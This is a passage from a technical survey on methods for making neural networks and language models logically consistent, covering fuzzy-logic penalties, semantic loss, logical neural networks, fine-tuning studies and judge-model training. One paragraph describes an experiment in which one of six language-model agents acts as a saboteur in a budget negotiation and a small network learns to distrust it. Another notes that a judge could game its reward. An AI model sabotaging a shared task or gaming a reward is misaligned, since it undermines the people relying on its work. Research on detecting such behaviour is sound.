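The operator determines which probability changes during training, and by how much. This table gives the gradients for the example. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value lowers the probability and a negative one raises it.

| Penalty | Value | Gradient for P(A) | Gradient for P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz: max(0, a − b) | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |
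| Gödel: 1 − max(1 − a, b) | 0.60 | 0 | −1 |
| Product: max(0, ln a − ln b) | 0.81 | 1.11 | −2.50 |

The Łukasiewicz penalty lowers P(A) and raises P(B) with equal strength until the violation disappears. The Gödel penalty changes only one of them. Here it raises P(B), but if P(B) were 0.05, it would lower P(A) instead.

The product penalty depends on the ratio of the probabilities. If P(A) = 0.02 and P(B) = 0.01, both statements are almost certainly false according to the model, yet the penalty is 0.69, nearly as large as in the main example. The Łukasiewicz penalty is 0.01.

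When a model's prediction breaks a rule, the right correction depends on what the object is. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the example of a model that labels an object as a raven but not black, which breaks the rule that all ravens are black. If the object is a black raven, the model should raise its belief in "black". But most things in the world are neither ravens nor black, so the model is more likely to be wrong about "raven".

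One experiment used handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if x is a zero and y is the same digit, y is a zero". Training without rules gave 95.0% accuracy. The Łukasiewicz implication raised this to 97.0%, but the product residuum lowered it to 94.0%. About 86% of the product residuum's gradient went into raising the truth values of conclusions, and only 1% of that went to conclusions that were true. The Gödel residuum, which never lowers the truth value of a premise, did worst, at 90.6%.

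Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained one network to read digits from labeled images and, using only rules, trained others to predict the sum or product of two digits. With 1,000 labeled digits, these other networks averaged 88.0% accuracy with the product residuum and 75.9% with Łukasiewicz.

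The two results are probably compatible. In the first experiment, the conclusions were usually false. In the second, the premises came from a network trained on labels and the conclusions from networks trained without them, so raising the conclusions was usually right. The best operator therefore depends on which side of the rule is more reliable, which researchers may not know in advance.

Medina Grespan and colleagues also found the Łukasiewicz and Gödel losses unstable, and had to make extra assumptions to train with them. One known weakness appears when a program combines many rules. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) shows that the Łukasiewicz "and" of n rules has a nonzero gradient only if their truth values add up to more than n − 1. Ten rules with truth values of 0.88 each add up to 8.8, less than the required 9, so the combined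 truth value is zero and so is the gradient for every rule. For ten rules, only one in 3.6 million possible combinations of truth values has a nonzero gradient. The Gödel "and" always has a nonzero gradient, but only for the rule with the lowest truth value, which may be a real exception, such as a raven painted red. Adding the logarithms of the truth values, as in the product penalty, avoids both problems.

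### Rules that should cost nothing

Fuzzy logic can also penalize a model for a rule that cannot be broken. "A implies A" is always true, but if A has truth value a, reading the rule as "not A, or A" with the product t-norm gives 1 − a + a². At a = 0.5 this is 0.75 instead of 1, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of A as if they were different statements.

Medina Grespan and colleagues averaged the truth values of such tautologies over all possible inputs. A perfect system would score 1 on each. "A implies A" scores 5/6 with the product version above. The Łukasiewicz operators and the product residuum did best overall, but "P is equivalent to P and P" scores only 0.75 with Łukasiewicz and 0.50 with the product residuum.

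The penalty can also depend on how someone writes the rule. "A implies B" and "A implies both A and B" mean the same thing, but their Łukasiewicz truth values in the example are 0.5 and 0.4. Xu, Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) when they tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that exactly one label is correct. One version had a truth value of 1 whatever the network predicted. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning never gave a useful training signal.

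### Semantic loss

Xu and colleagues' alternative uses the probability that the rule holds, calculated as in ModelLog by treating A and B as independent:

| A | B | Permitted? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| true | false | no | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| false | true | yes | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| false | false | yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |

The permitted combinations add up to 0.46, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. For a rule α about any number of statements, the formula is

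semantic loss = −ln Σ Π qᵢ

The sum runs over all combinations that satisfy α. In each combination, qᵢ is pᵢ if statement i is true and 1 − pᵢ if it is false.

The loss depends only on which combinations the rule permits, so two equivalent ways of writing a rule have the same loss. A tautology permits every combination, so its probability is 1 and its loss is 0. Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, this is the only loss that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. One requirement is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss. For instance, "A and B" is stricter than "A implies B", and its loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. Another is that a rule about a single statement must act like an ordinary label.

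To find the gradients, write a for P(A) and b for P(B). The only forbidden combination has probability a(1 − b), so the loss is −ln(1 − a + ab). Its derivatives are:

- For P(A): (1 − b) / (1 − a + ab) = 0.6 / 0.46 ≈ 1.30
- For P(B): −a / (1 − a + ab) = −0.9 / 0.46 ≈ −1.96

A training step therefore raises the model's belief that an albatross is an animal and also lowers its belief that an albatross is a bird. Both changes make the rule more likely to hold, and the rule doesn't show which belief was wrong.

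As with the negation penalty, labeling A as true keeps P(A) from falling only if λ is small enough. The task loss −ln P(A) has a gradient of −1.11, so P(A) rises from the start if λ is below about 0.85. At λ = 1, training lowers P(A) until P(B) rises above about 0.44.

A confident belief also moves less than these gradients suggest. A network typically computes each probability p by passing a score, which can be any number, through the same S-shaped function that a linear probe uses. The gradient for the score is the gradient for the probability times p(1 − p), so the score gradients are 0.12 for A and −0.47 for B. If the two scores could change independently, one training step of size 1 would lower P(A) from 0.90 to 0.89 and raise P(B) from 0.40 to 0.52.

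Product fuzzy logic also gives this rule, written as "not A, or B", a truth value of 0.46. Semantic loss and product fuzzy logic agree whenever each statement appears only once in the formula. They differ on "A implies A", where semantic loss correctly gives a penalty of zero.

Semantic loss is stricter than the probability rule. If P(A) and P(B) are both 0.5, they satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B), so the Łukasiewicz penalty and Li and colleagues' penalty are both zero. The semantic loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, and it reaches zero only when the model gives A a probability of 0 or B a probability of 1. Xu and colleagues use this to learn from unlabeled images. Under the rule that exactly one label is correct, a network that gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.54, and one that gives each a third has a loss of 0.81. The network can therefore lower its loss on an unlabeled image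 by concentrating probability on one label. However, like ModelLog's score, semantic loss penalizes justified uncertainty.

### Adding up the combinations with circuits

Two statements have four combinations of true and false, 20 have about a million, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that the rule permits is called weighted model counting. This problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast in every case.

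A program can exploit the structure of many useful rules. Before training, it compiles the rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. It then replaces each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition, feeds in the model's probabilities, and calculates the total.

This works only if the circuit has two properties. The inputs to an "and" must not share any statements, or multiplying their probabilities would be wrong. At most one input to an "or" can be true at a time, or addition would count some combinations twice. "Not A, or B" lacks the second property. Adding the probabilities of "not A" (0.1) and "B" (0.4) gives 0.5, which counts the 0.04 for "A false, B true" twice. The compiler can rewrite the rule as "not A, or both A and B", whose two parts can't both be true. This gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

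Circuits save time by reusing partial results. To find the probability that exactly one of three labels is true, a program can go through the labels in order and keep two totals:

| Labels so far | None true | Exactly one true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.582 |

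The loss is −ln 0.582, or 0.54, as before. Each new label adds only a few multiplications, so the work grows in proportion to the number of labels instead of its square. A second pass through the circuit, from the output back to the inputs, gives all the gradients. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues predicted how people would rank four types of sushi. They used 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each type in each position. Only 24 of the 65,536 possible combinations are valid rankings. For some rules, however, every suitable circuit is exponentially large, which makes the method impractical.

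### Rules about generated text

Semantic loss multiplies the probabilities of individual statements. A language model that writes text doesn't provide these probabilities, because the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it.

Suppose a model writes two words, its answer to A and then its answer to B. It answers "yes" to A with probability 0.9. It then answers "yes" to B with probability 0.35 if its first answer was "yes", and 0.85 if it was "no". Overall, P(B) is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.4, as before. But the model breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, so the rule holds with probability 0.415 instead of 0.46.

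The exact calculation is easy with two words. In a longer text, even the probability that the tenth token is a particular word requires a sum over every possible sequence of the first nine. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) point out in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that this makes the problem #P-hard even for a rule about a single token, however simple its circuit.

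Their solution, pseudo-semantic loss, looks only at small changes to a text that the model has written:

1. Sample a text from the model, such as "yes, no".
2. At each position, try every possible token while keeping all the other tokens fixed, and compute the model's probability for each altered text.
3. Rescale these so that the options at each position add up to 1.
4. Treat the positions as independent, feed the new probabilities into the circuit, and take the negative logarithm of the result.

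For the first position in the example, "yes, no" has probability 0.585 and "no, no" has 0.015, so "yes" gets 0.585 / 0.6 = 0.975. For the second position, "yes" gets 0.35 and "no" gets 0.65. The estimated probability that the rule holds is 1 − 0.975 × 0.65, or about 0.37, which gives a loss of about 1.00. The exact probability is 0.415, and the exact loss is 0.88. Averaged over all the texts the model might write, the estimated probability would be 0.456, so it is an approximation even with unlimited samples.

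The second step can require a lot of computation, since a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million single-token alterations. But the circuit is the same as in ordinary semantic loss, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the approximation stays close to the model's own distribution near the sampled text.

They applied the method to Sudoku solutions, to paths on a map, and to a list of offensive words that a language model should avoid. These rules all concern which symbols may appear. A rule about meaning is harder to handle this way, because someone must first specify which texts assert, for example, that an albatross is a bird. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about each statement in a separate prompt, as Calanzone and colleagues do when they measure beliefs. Each statement's probability then comes from a single next-token prediction, and ordinary semantic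 loss is enough.

### Neurons with two truth values

Fuzzy penalties and semantic loss influence a network only during training. Nothing checks the rules when the network makes a prediction, so its answers aren't guaranteed to be consistent, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) points out. Other systems build the rules into the network itself.

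The network in *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) has one neuron for each basic statement and one for each "and", "or", "not" or "implies" in the rules. Each neuron stores a lower and an upper bound on the truth value of its statement or formula. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean that the truth value is unknown, and two bounds near 1 mean that the statement or formula is true. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the network has reached a contradiction.

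The network computes its bounds with upward and downward passes. An upward pass computes the bounds of a formula from those of its parts. A downward pass uses the bounds of the formula and some of its parts to tighten the bounds of the remaining parts. Suppose that A has a truth value of at least 0.9, that the rule "A implies B" has a truth value of at least 0.8, and that other evidence limits B to at most 0.4. With Łukasiewicz operators, A and the rule require B to be at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. B's lower bound of 0.7 is then above its upper bound of 0.4, so no truth value satisfies both.

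Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, use the size of this overlap as a penalty:

penalty = max(0, lower bound − upper bound)

The penalty for B is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The total loss is the task loss plus a weight times the sum of these penalties over all formulas.

This penalizes an internal contradiction directly, because both bounds belong to the same statement in the same network. It doesn't penalize uncertainty, since the penalty is zero when the bounds are 0 and 1. Using two bounds also separates a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either. If the model has no evidence about a statement, the bounds are 0 and 1. If it has strong evidence both for and against the statement, the bounds cross.

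Training can remove the contradiction without changing the truth values the network assigns to A or B. In Riegel and colleagues' design, each input to a logical neuron has an adjustable weight, so training can reduce the influence of a rule that often causes conflicts. This is useful when some rules are wrong, but it means a low penalty doesn't prove that the network follows the original rules.

Sulc and Naddour extend the design to modal logic, which covers statements such as "this is necessarily true" or "agent 2 believes this". Their network evaluates each statement in several "worlds", which can be moments in time or the views of different agents. It can also learn how much each world should count when evaluating statements in the others.

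In one experiment, six copies of a language model negotiated a budget, and one of them was a saboteur. A separate classifier estimated how strongly each agent's messages supported or contradicted the claim that the budget was fair. The support became the lower bound, and one minus the contradiction became the upper bound. An agent with 0.7 for support and 0.6 for contradiction would have a lower bound of 0.7 and an upper bound of 0.4, so its bounds would cross. A small logical network assessed the agents, and training reduced the trust it assigned to those whose bounds crossed. Training changed only this network, so it didn't make the language models themselves more consistent.

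This penalty is difficult to use on an ordinary language model, because no neuron in such a model is assigned to "an albatross is a bird" and the model stores no bounds. Using a single probability as both bounds would never produce a penalty, so researchers would have to construct two different bounds, for example by taking P(A) as the lower bound and 1 − P(not A) as the upper one. If P(A) = 0.9 and P(not A) = 0.3, the bounds are 0.9 and 0.7 and the penalty is 0.2. This is the negation gap, P(A) + P(not A) − 1, except that the penalty ignores cases where the sum is below 1. Researchers could also take the bounds from probes, but the penalty would then apply to the probes' readings, which may not be what the model uses to produce its answers.

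## Do rule-based penalties reduce contradictory answers?

In 2019, Li and colleagues ran an early test of rule-based penalties on a large language network, using sentence pairs. They reported that BERT became more consistent and stayed accurate when they added penalties for breaking the rules of symmetry and transitivity. But BERT only had to choose among three labels, and the tests used the same two rules as the training. A chatbot that answers factual questions can contradict itself in many more ways.

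### Training a language model on facts and rules

Calanzone and colleagues applied semantic loss to language models and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent". They took their facts from BeliefBank, a dataset that Kassner and colleagues released in 2021. Each fact consists of an entity, a property and a label, such as "albatross, is a bird, true". The dataset also has 2,224 general implications between properties.

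The training set has 1,072 facts about 7 entities, and the test set has 12,636 facts about 85 entities. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that 796 of the training facts can serve as the premise of a rule and 276 appear only as conclusions. Applying the general implications to each entity gives 14,005 specific rules for training and 169,913 for testing. In the main experiment, the model gets the rules and the labels of the 796 premises, but not the labels of the 276 conclusions.

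A bare implication would be a poor teacher, because a model can satisfy "A implies B" by rejecting A. The researchers therefore add the known label to the rule. If A is labeled true, the constraint becomes "A, and A implies B", and only one combination satisfies it: both statements are true. With probabilities a and b, the loss is

−ln(ab) = −ln a − ln b

This is the ordinary loss for two statements labeled true. If A is labeled false, the constraint permits either answer to B, and the loss is −ln(1 − a). So this kind of training has the same effect as labeling the conclusions that follow from the labeled facts.

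The first tests used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The researchers compared their models with a control, ordinary fine-tuning on labeled facts, and with ConCoRD, which corrects a model's answers without retraining it. Implication consistency is the share of rules with an accepted premise for which the model also accepts the conclusion, so it equals one minus the conditional violation rate.

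| Training of Macaw-Large | F1 on facts | Implication consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, answers corrected by ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary, premises only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, premises only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss, 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary, 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss, 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
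| Ordinary, 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Training on the premises and rules cut the violation rate from 17% to 1% on entities the model had not seen in training, and it also made the model more accurate. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest when labels were scarce. With 5% of the facts (about 54 labels), the penalty raised both consistency and accuracy by about 0.1. With 10%, it raised consistency slightly but lowered accuracy, and with 75% it no longer helped.

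The control trained on premises alone is a weak comparison because about 90% of the facts are false and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. A fairer control would be fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the labeled facts plus the conclusions that the rules produce from them. The results at 75% suggest that this control would do well, since ordinary training matched the penalty once it had labels for most of the conclusions. The experiment therefore shows that the rules contain useful information, but not that a logical penalty teaches it better than extra labels would.

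### The model learns the rules it is trained on

In a second experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained one version of Llama-2 7B on the negation rule, another on implications with known premises, and a third on both. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The negation column below gives the share of pairs in which the model answered a statement and its negation differently. Lower perplexity means the model is better at predicting ordinary text, here from Wikipedia.

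| Llama-2 model | F1 on facts | Negation | Implication | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 52.3 |
| 7B, untrained, reasoning step by step | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 52.3 |
| 70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implication rule | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 67.2 |
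| 7B, both rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 62.2 |

"Untrained" here means without any of this fine-tuning. The table omits another score, for reversed implications, because its published formulas count pairs that obey the rule as violations.

The model trained on implications was almost perfect on facts and implications, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation in 99% of pairs, up from 66% before training. A likely explanation is that its training statements contained no negations, so it learned which answers went with words like "albatross" and "bird" and learned to ignore the word "not". Training on negation alone modestly improved consistency on negation, but implication consistency fell from 0.45 to 0.14.

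Training on both rules fixed most of this. The resulting 7B model was far more consistent than the untrained 70B model on both kinds of rule. It still contradicted itself on 18% of negations, and its F1 on facts was 0.75, well below the 0.98 of the model trained on implications alone. Llama-3.1 8B improved by similar amounts. Its consistency rose from 0.42 to 0.80 on negation and from 0.54 to 0.76 on implication, and its F1 on facts rose from 0.45 to 0.73.

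Ordinary fine-tuning, the control, used labels for both premises and conclusions, yet it made Llama-2 less accurate than it was before training. Macaw-Large reached an F1 of 0.97 with 75% of the same kind of labels. Llama-2's poor result is therefore probably due to a badly tuned training run, so the penalty's lead over this control is weak evidence for the penalty.

The penalty also somewhat reduced general language ability. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that it did not harm fluency, but perplexity rose by 19% to 28%. In one case it rose from 52 to 62 after training on both rules. A perplexity of 52 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 52 equally likely tokens. For Llama-3.1 8B, the reported perplexity is 78.22 both before and after training. A retrained model is unlikely to match to two decimal places, so this may be one measurement reported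 twice. Perplexity on encyclopedia text also doesn't measure whether a model has become worse at following instructions or solving problems.

### Repairing the answers afterward

Another program can also correct a model's answers without changing the model. BeliefBank was originally both a dataset and a system of this kind. It stored a model's answers and passed them to a weighted constraint solver. Each rule had a weight, and each answer had a weight that reflected the model's confidence. The solver looked for the set of answers that minimized the total weight of changed answers and violated rules.

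Suppose a model accepts "an albatross is a bird" with confidence 0.9 but rejects "an albatross is an animal" with confidence 0.6, and the rule that birds are animals has a weight of 2.

| Bird | Animal | What it costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | breaking the rule | 2.0 |
| no | no | changing the first answer | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | changing the second answer | 0.6 |
| no | yes | changing both answers | 1.5 |

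The solver picks the third row, which corrects the model's error. But if the model had rejected "animal" with a confidence of 0.95, the repair with the lowest penalty would have been to deny that an albatross is a bird. Both answers would then be consistent but wrong. BeliefBank also asked the model questions again with relevant stored beliefs added to the prompt, which could help in such cases.

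BeliefBank's rules have to be written by people, whereas ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues presented in 2022, replaces them with a second network trained on natural language inference. This network estimates whether one candidate answer entails or contradicts another, and a solver then selects the most compatible set of answers. In the comparison above, ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's implication consistency from 0.83 to 0.91. Semantic loss reached 0.99, but it used labeled facts and the dataset's own rules, while ConCoRD inferred the relations between statements.

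Repair slows every batch of answers. Answering the BeliefBank questions took 3,669 seconds with ConCoRD and 2,405 seconds with the retrained model. Calanzone and colleagues also point out that a solver guarantees consistency only among the answers it receives together. A user's questions about birds on Monday and animals on Tuesday can still get conflicting answers if nothing carries over between the two days. However, a solver works with models whose weights are not public, and an operator can correct a faulty rule without retraining.

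Deductive closure training, a 2024 method by Akyürek and colleagues, aims to reduce contradictions by changing the training data. The model first writes statements that follow from or contradict a set of seed statements. The method then uses the model's own probabilities to find the most plausible consistent set, and fine-tunes the model on that set. It can treat seeds from a trusted source as true. Seeds generated by the model require no outside labels, but if the model assigns high probability to a false statement, that statement's consequences can end up in the training set.

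| Method | Needed for training | Needed for answering |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank's solver | nothing | rules, a memory of past answers, a solver |
| ConCoRD | nothing, given an existing inference network | the inference network and a solver |
| Deductive closure training | seed statements, generated consequences, fine-tuning | the model alone |
| Semantic loss | labeled facts, rules, fine-tuning | the model alone |

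Calanzone and colleagues suggest combining these methods by running a solver on the answers of a model already trained with semantic loss. The solver should then have fewer contradictions to repair.

### A consistency reward for judge models

Developers often use one language model to judge whether another has followed a list of rules. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the list, the overall verdict is the logical "or" of the verdicts on the individual rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges' verdicts are consistent with this logic.

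Liao and colleagues gave six judge models 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's model specification, a document that describes how the company's models should behave. Each judge answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" when asked whether a response broke the rules, and these answers were scored as 1, ½ and 0. A judge's score for the whole list should equal the highest score it gives any single rule when asked about each rule in a separate conversation. The researchers call a judge inconsistent on a response if these two scores differ.

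In one example, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this response broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of responses with only two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57. Chance explains little of this, because repeated judgments rarely disagreed, and the rate of disagreement barely changed with the number of rules. The judges could also apply the "or" correctly. When they had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. The inconsistency arose because the judges were more lenient on each rule when they saw it among others. Requiring the list reduced inconsistency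 in three models but increased it in two.

Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, assigns each a reward, and makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the estimated probability that the overall verdict agrees with the original model's separate verdicts on the individual rules.

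To estimate that probability, they asked the original model about each rule twice. Suppose that a list has three rules and that the answers are as follows:

- Rule 1: "yes" once and "no" once.
- Rule 2: "no" both times.
- Rule 3: "unsure" once and "no" once.

Rule 1 gives "yes" half the time, so the correct overall verdict is "yes" with probability 0.5. It is "unsure" when rule 1 gives "no" and rule 3 gives "unsure", which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It is "no" with the remaining probability of 0.25. A verdict of "yes" therefore has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for "unsure" or "no".

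A judge might also earn a high reward by changing its verdicts on individual rules. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for diverging from the original model. They also rewarded complete lists of verdicts and overall verdicts that matched the list.

On conversations held out from training, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the verdicts on individual rules. The trained judge still used all three answers, so it had not learned to say "yes" every time. Its average reasoning length rose from 1,600 tokens to about 2,200.

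This is a large improvement, but the overall verdict is trained to match the original model's verdicts on isolated rules, which may be too strict. If a judge wrongly reported a violation of each rule 2% of the time, independently, it would report at least one false violation among 57 rules in 68% of conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Training the overall verdict to match would then make the judge consistently too strict. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training the individual verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid, and they argue that developers should make this choice openly.

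Some of the inconsistency comes from the rules themselves. Liao and colleagues also used a program to rewrite the list of rules while leaving the judge unchanged. With the two best versions, 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and only 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions added rules about which other rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

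### When a language model writes the rules

All these methods need someone to supply suitable rules, and writing them as formulas takes expertise. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models translate plain descriptions into formulas. They then used the formulas in a semantic loss, with a weight of λ = 1, to train classifiers for 18 tasks, such as recognizing events on a road, solving sudoku and ranking types of sushi. They measured consistency as the share of test predictions that obey the correct formula.

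The table shows the effect of the loss on five of the tasks when it used formulas written by experts.

| Task | Consistency without the loss | Consistency with it | F1 without it | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Sudoku | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Road events | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Warcraft maps | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digit sums | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

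Consistency rose by about 0.09 on average across the 18 tasks, and more than half of that came from the sushi task. Several classifiers already satisfied their rules almost perfectly, so they had little room to improve. F1 barely changed except on a few heavily constrained tasks, notably sudoku.

In the sushi experiment, the network became more consistent without learning much more about which sushi people prefer. Most of its predictions became valid rankings, but F1 rose by only 0.02, and the share of individual outputs that were correct fell from 0.76 to 0.72.

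When the models received detailed descriptions, most of their usable formulas were exactly right and worked about as well as the experts'. With vaguer descriptions, only about half of the usable formulas were right. With these descriptions, the average gain in consistency fell from about 0.10 to 0.03 for two of the three models that wrote formulas, and became a loss of 0.02 for the third. In the worst case, a bad formula lowered a classifier's consistency from 0.91 to 0.03.

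Formulas that forbade valid answers did the most damage. The penalty then discourages answers that the labels encourage, and the network can end up fitting neither the labels nor the formula. Formulas that permitted too much were usually harmless, because the network still learned from the labels to avoid most invalid answers. One such formula allowed about 19 times as many combinations as the correct one, yet consistency rose slightly. A loose version of a rule is therefore safer than a strict one when its author is unsure.

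Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a stricter alternative, the semantic probabilistic layer. It sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest, so its predictions always obey the rule if the formula is correct. Its F1 was higher than that of semantic loss on sushi rankings (0.29 against 0.18), but lower on one set of images with 100 classes (0.35 against 0.53). The layer also needs a fixed list of possible outputs, which a chatbot writing freely does not have.

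### How far the gains carry over

The best evidence of transfer is for new facts under familiar rules. The BeliefBank test covers 85 entities after training on seven, but the general implications are the same in both. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that training carries over because the two sets contain facts with similar meanings. If a model learns that an albatross can fly because it is a bird, it may extend the inference to other birds. The researchers give the cockerel as an example of a correct extension, although cockerels can fly only short distances, and the same inference would be wrong for penguins.

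They ran a second test of this kind with ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday knowledge. They trained Llama-2 7B on 1,227 rules about humans, dogs, cats, mammals, cars and boats, then asked it about 432 more specific entities that should inherit properties from these six. F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and implication consistency from 0.63 to 0.80. Negation consistency improved less, from 0.26 to 0.42, even though the training included the negation rule, so the model still gave the same answer to a statement and its negation in 58% of pairs. The test facts were properties that the specific entity shares with its parent, so part of the gain on facts may come from a greater tendency to say "yes".

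The Llama-2 results on transfer to new rules are mostly discouraging. Training on implication destroyed consistency on negation, and training on negation damaged consistency on implication. Transfer to longer chains of the same kind of rule looks better. Calanzone and colleagues tested the models trained on BeliefBank, without further training, on 302 trees of science statements from the EntailmentBank dataset. In one tree, "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" together imply that the ice undergoes a phase change. Combined with the statement that phase changes do not alter mass, this implies that the mass of the ice stays the same.

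The models trained on implications, alone or with negation, broke fewer of these rules than the original model at every depth of the tree. Training on negation alone did not help. However, a model that says "yes" to everything never breaks an implication, and the test cannot detect this because every statement in the trees is true. The concern is greatest for the model trained only on implications, which often ignored "not" in the BeliefBank test.

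It is unclear whether the effect of these penalties transfers to new wordings. Calanzone and colleagues alternated between two answer formats in training and averaged the main scores over four sets of prompts and labels, which makes the results less dependent on one phrasing. But the average does not separate familiar wordings from new ones, and they list sensitivity to the prompt format as a limitation. They also generated the negated statements from templates, so a model could learn to recognize the template's "is not" and still fail on "it is false that" or "by no means". Testing each negation in several forms, as Yoon and colleagues did, would show whether this happens.

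None of these experiments tests whether the training reduces contradictions in free text. The LoCo-LMs based on Llama wrote at most four tokens per answer, the judge models gave verdicts in a fixed format, and Bortolotti and colleagues trained classifiers. Liao and colleagues also leave open whether a more consistent judge improves the behavior of models trained with it.

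## What happens when activations are trained to agree?

Rule-based penalties act on a model's answers, and someone has to supply the rules. Researchers can instead collect pairs of prompts that should get the same answer and penalize the distance between the two prompts' activations, which requires no formulas. But in most of the pairs used so far, one prompt is the other with an irrelevant cue added, so the training teaches the model to ignore such cues more than it teaches logic.

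### Pairs of logically equivalent prompts

Contrastive Consistency Tuning, from Yadla's *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*, is the method closest to logic. A program rewrites problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter, two benchmarks that ask whether a conclusion follows from a set of English statements. It uses five rules, each of which produces an equivalent problem with a different structure, as contraposition would. Fine-tuning then combines the next-token loss with a penalty on the distance between the activations for the two versions.

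After this training, the contradiction rates of Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B were 19 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, with little or no loss in overall accuracy.

The website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, has only an abstract of this work, so the result supports a limited claim. The abstract doesn't specify the five rules, the layer, the measure of distance or the penalty weight. It also omits the contradiction rates of the two trained models, which matter because a fall from 60% to 40% would mean something different from a fall from 25% to 5%.

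The improvement may also come from the extra prompts rather than the penalty on activations. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, 2025) improved logical and arithmetic reasoning by adding varied phrasings of the questions to the training data. A fair control for Yadla's method would therefore train on both versions of every problem, with correct answers but no penalty. Yadla describes the comparison only as "vanilla" fine-tuning, which may have used the original versions alone.

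Yadla also reports contradiction rates of about 30% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concludes that scale alone does not solve the problem. Both models date from 2024, and the newer o4-mini was almost always consistent on Gu and Chen's similar test.

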